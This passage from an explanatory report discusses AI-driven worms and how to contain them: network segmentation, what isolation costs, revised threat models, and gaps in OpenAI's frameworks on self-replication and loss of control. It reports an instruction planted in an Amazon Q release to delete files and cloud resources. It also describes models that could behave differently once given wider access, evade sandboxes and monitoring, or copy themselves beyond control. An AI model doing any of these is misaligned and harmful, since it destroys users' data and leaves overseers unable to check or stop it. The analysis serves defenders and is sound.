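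In the second version of the example, the defender isolates messages, quarantines incoming files, locks the agents' settings and removes infected agents sooner. The number of infections then falls by about 62% a generation. Some infections still pass between the groups, but too few to sustain the outbreak.

### Defences inside the network

Guan and colleagues propose dividing networks into small segments, which reduces the number of machines a worm can reach. They also propose checking every request for access, including requests from machines already inside the network. On many networks, a machine inside the outer firewall can use internal services with few further checks, so a worm running on that machine can use them too.

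A worm with a valid password can pass a check on every request, which is why *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists revoking stolen credentials alongside isolation and patching. Defenders should revoke them before reconnecting a cleaned machine, because Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies of the worm can take it over again.

Patching one flaw closes only one route to a worm that looks for any weakness. The Toronto researchers therefore recommend that organisations use AI to search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does. They also want automatic ways to confirm that a patch works, and better forecasts of how long patches will take. Installing less software on each machine would also help, since each program may contain flaws.

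Attackers can run the same searches, but an organisation can start before any attack and already knows how its machines are set up. Whether that advantage is enough depends on how quickly the organisation fixes the flaws it finds. A patch for the flaw that WannaCry used was available months before the outbreak.

These proposals are sensible because the worm has to reach a machine and find a way in, and each measure makes one of those steps harder. But the Toronto experiment did not test them, so nobody knows how far this worm would get against a well-run network.

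Harmful instructions can also get around segmentation by arriving in every segment at once through a trusted update. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add an instruction to an official release of Amazon's AI coding assistant, Amazon Q, telling it to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon found that a syntax error kept the instruction from running. *Compositional Threat Analysis* calls this a near miss because the attacker's mistake, rather than the release process, stopped the instruction. To guard against such cases, an organisation has to check updates before installing them and require separate approval before its agents delete important data.

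### What isolation costs

A machine without an internet connection can't download its own patches. Somebody has to bring them in on removable media, which is also how Stuxnet crossed its air gap, and they usually arrive later than they otherwise would. The delay can cancel much of the benefit of isolation. Suppose isolation reduces the number of machines each copy of a worm can reach from 30 to 12, and the worm succeeds on 5% of them. Each copy would then produce an average of 0.6 new copies instead of 1.5, and the outbreak would shrink. If late patches double the success rate to 10%, the average rises to 1.2 and the outbreak grows.

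Isolation also keeps out people who might help. A security company can't watch a network that sends it nothing, as Symantec found when Iran blocked Stuxnet's servers. Defenders can still see some of what happens if they send records to a separate machine that the isolated ones can't alter, but then they have to build and guard another connection.

The biggest drawback of containment for an AI developer may be lost work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release, and was keeping its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. Many research jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until they could meet a stricter security standard. These pauses indicate how much delay can result from improving containment after work has begun, not how much routine containment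 slows work.

Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a job needs. Monitoring is separate from isolation, but a developer who doesn't fully trust the isolation needs both.

A model also has to leave containment to be of much use to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. When its own staff use them, it relies on alignment tests and close monitoring, and after public release it focuses on preventing misuse and misalignment at scale. The strictest containment therefore applies when the fewest people depend on the model. This makes sense if the earlier stages reveal how the model will behave later, but a model that behaves differently once it has wider access could pass the earlier checks.

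### How a threat model should change

A system that carries or can make its own plan may keep advancing an attack after its operator loses contact. For such systems, defenders should drop the assumption, common in malware threat models, that progress stops at that point. They should ask what the system could do with the machines, passwords and information available to it when contact is cut.

How much containment helps depends as much on the model's surroundings as on the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis* argues that defenders should assess the whole system, including the tools and permissions its scaffold provides. Testing the model alone would not be enough, because the same model might produce only alarming text in a chat window but delete a company's files if it had an administrator's password.

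Defenders should stop ranking machines only by the value of what they hold, since a worm can use any of them to reach others. A machine with a good graphics processor deserves particular attention because it could run the model that plans attacks for the other infected machines.

The threat model should state what would happen if containment failed, and who could then stop the system. OpenAI has begun to ask for something similar in its own work. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other hazardous industries. OpenAI was still working on a framework for them, and conceded that it would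 be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### Self-replication in OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company measures and what it must do when a model has them. Its three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and each has thresholds that trigger safeguards. "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" is instead a Research Category, meaning a possible danger that OpenAI is still studying.

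An earlier version of the framework tracked self-replication as part of a broader category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI moved it in April 2025 because it thought the threat model was not yet mature enough. That was reasonable at the time, but the 2026 Toronto and Palisade experiments have made the threat much more concrete. The only response the framework lists for this category is to make it a Tracked Category.

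The gap is smaller than it looks, because the definition leaves out replication that uses an ability OpenAI already tracks. A worm that breaks into machines uses hacking skills, so it seems to belong under cybersecurity. The replication category would cover a model that, for example, earned money and rented computers to run more copies of itself.

Some worms could still fall below the cybersecurity thresholds. A model reaches the lower of the two, High, if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. The Toronto machines were not hardened, so the worm's model would not clearly reach High. But a worm that can take over only poorly protected machines may still find a great many of them.

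OpenAI's framework also sets a very high threshold for harm, at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya, which Guan and colleagues say cost more than $10 billion, would probably not have met it. It would count under OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations and includes single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

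The governance framework has a category for loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. None of its three tiers explicitly mentions self-replication. The closest example, in the highest tier, is a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement, so they may change considerably.

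The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI argue that a misaligned model is safe because the system's design gives it no way to cause harm or to persist long enough to do so. This is close to the old case for boxing. OpenAI also recognises that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk.

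OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. It was still applying the existing thresholds in September, when it placed Astra at the highest level for cybersecurity, and it appears not to have released a new version by early December. The rewrite would be a good place to say how the company will treat a model that can keep copies of itself running.

Even a stricter framework would apply only to OpenAI's own models, and the Toronto worm ran on an open-weight one. The current framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another company releases a highly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other company.
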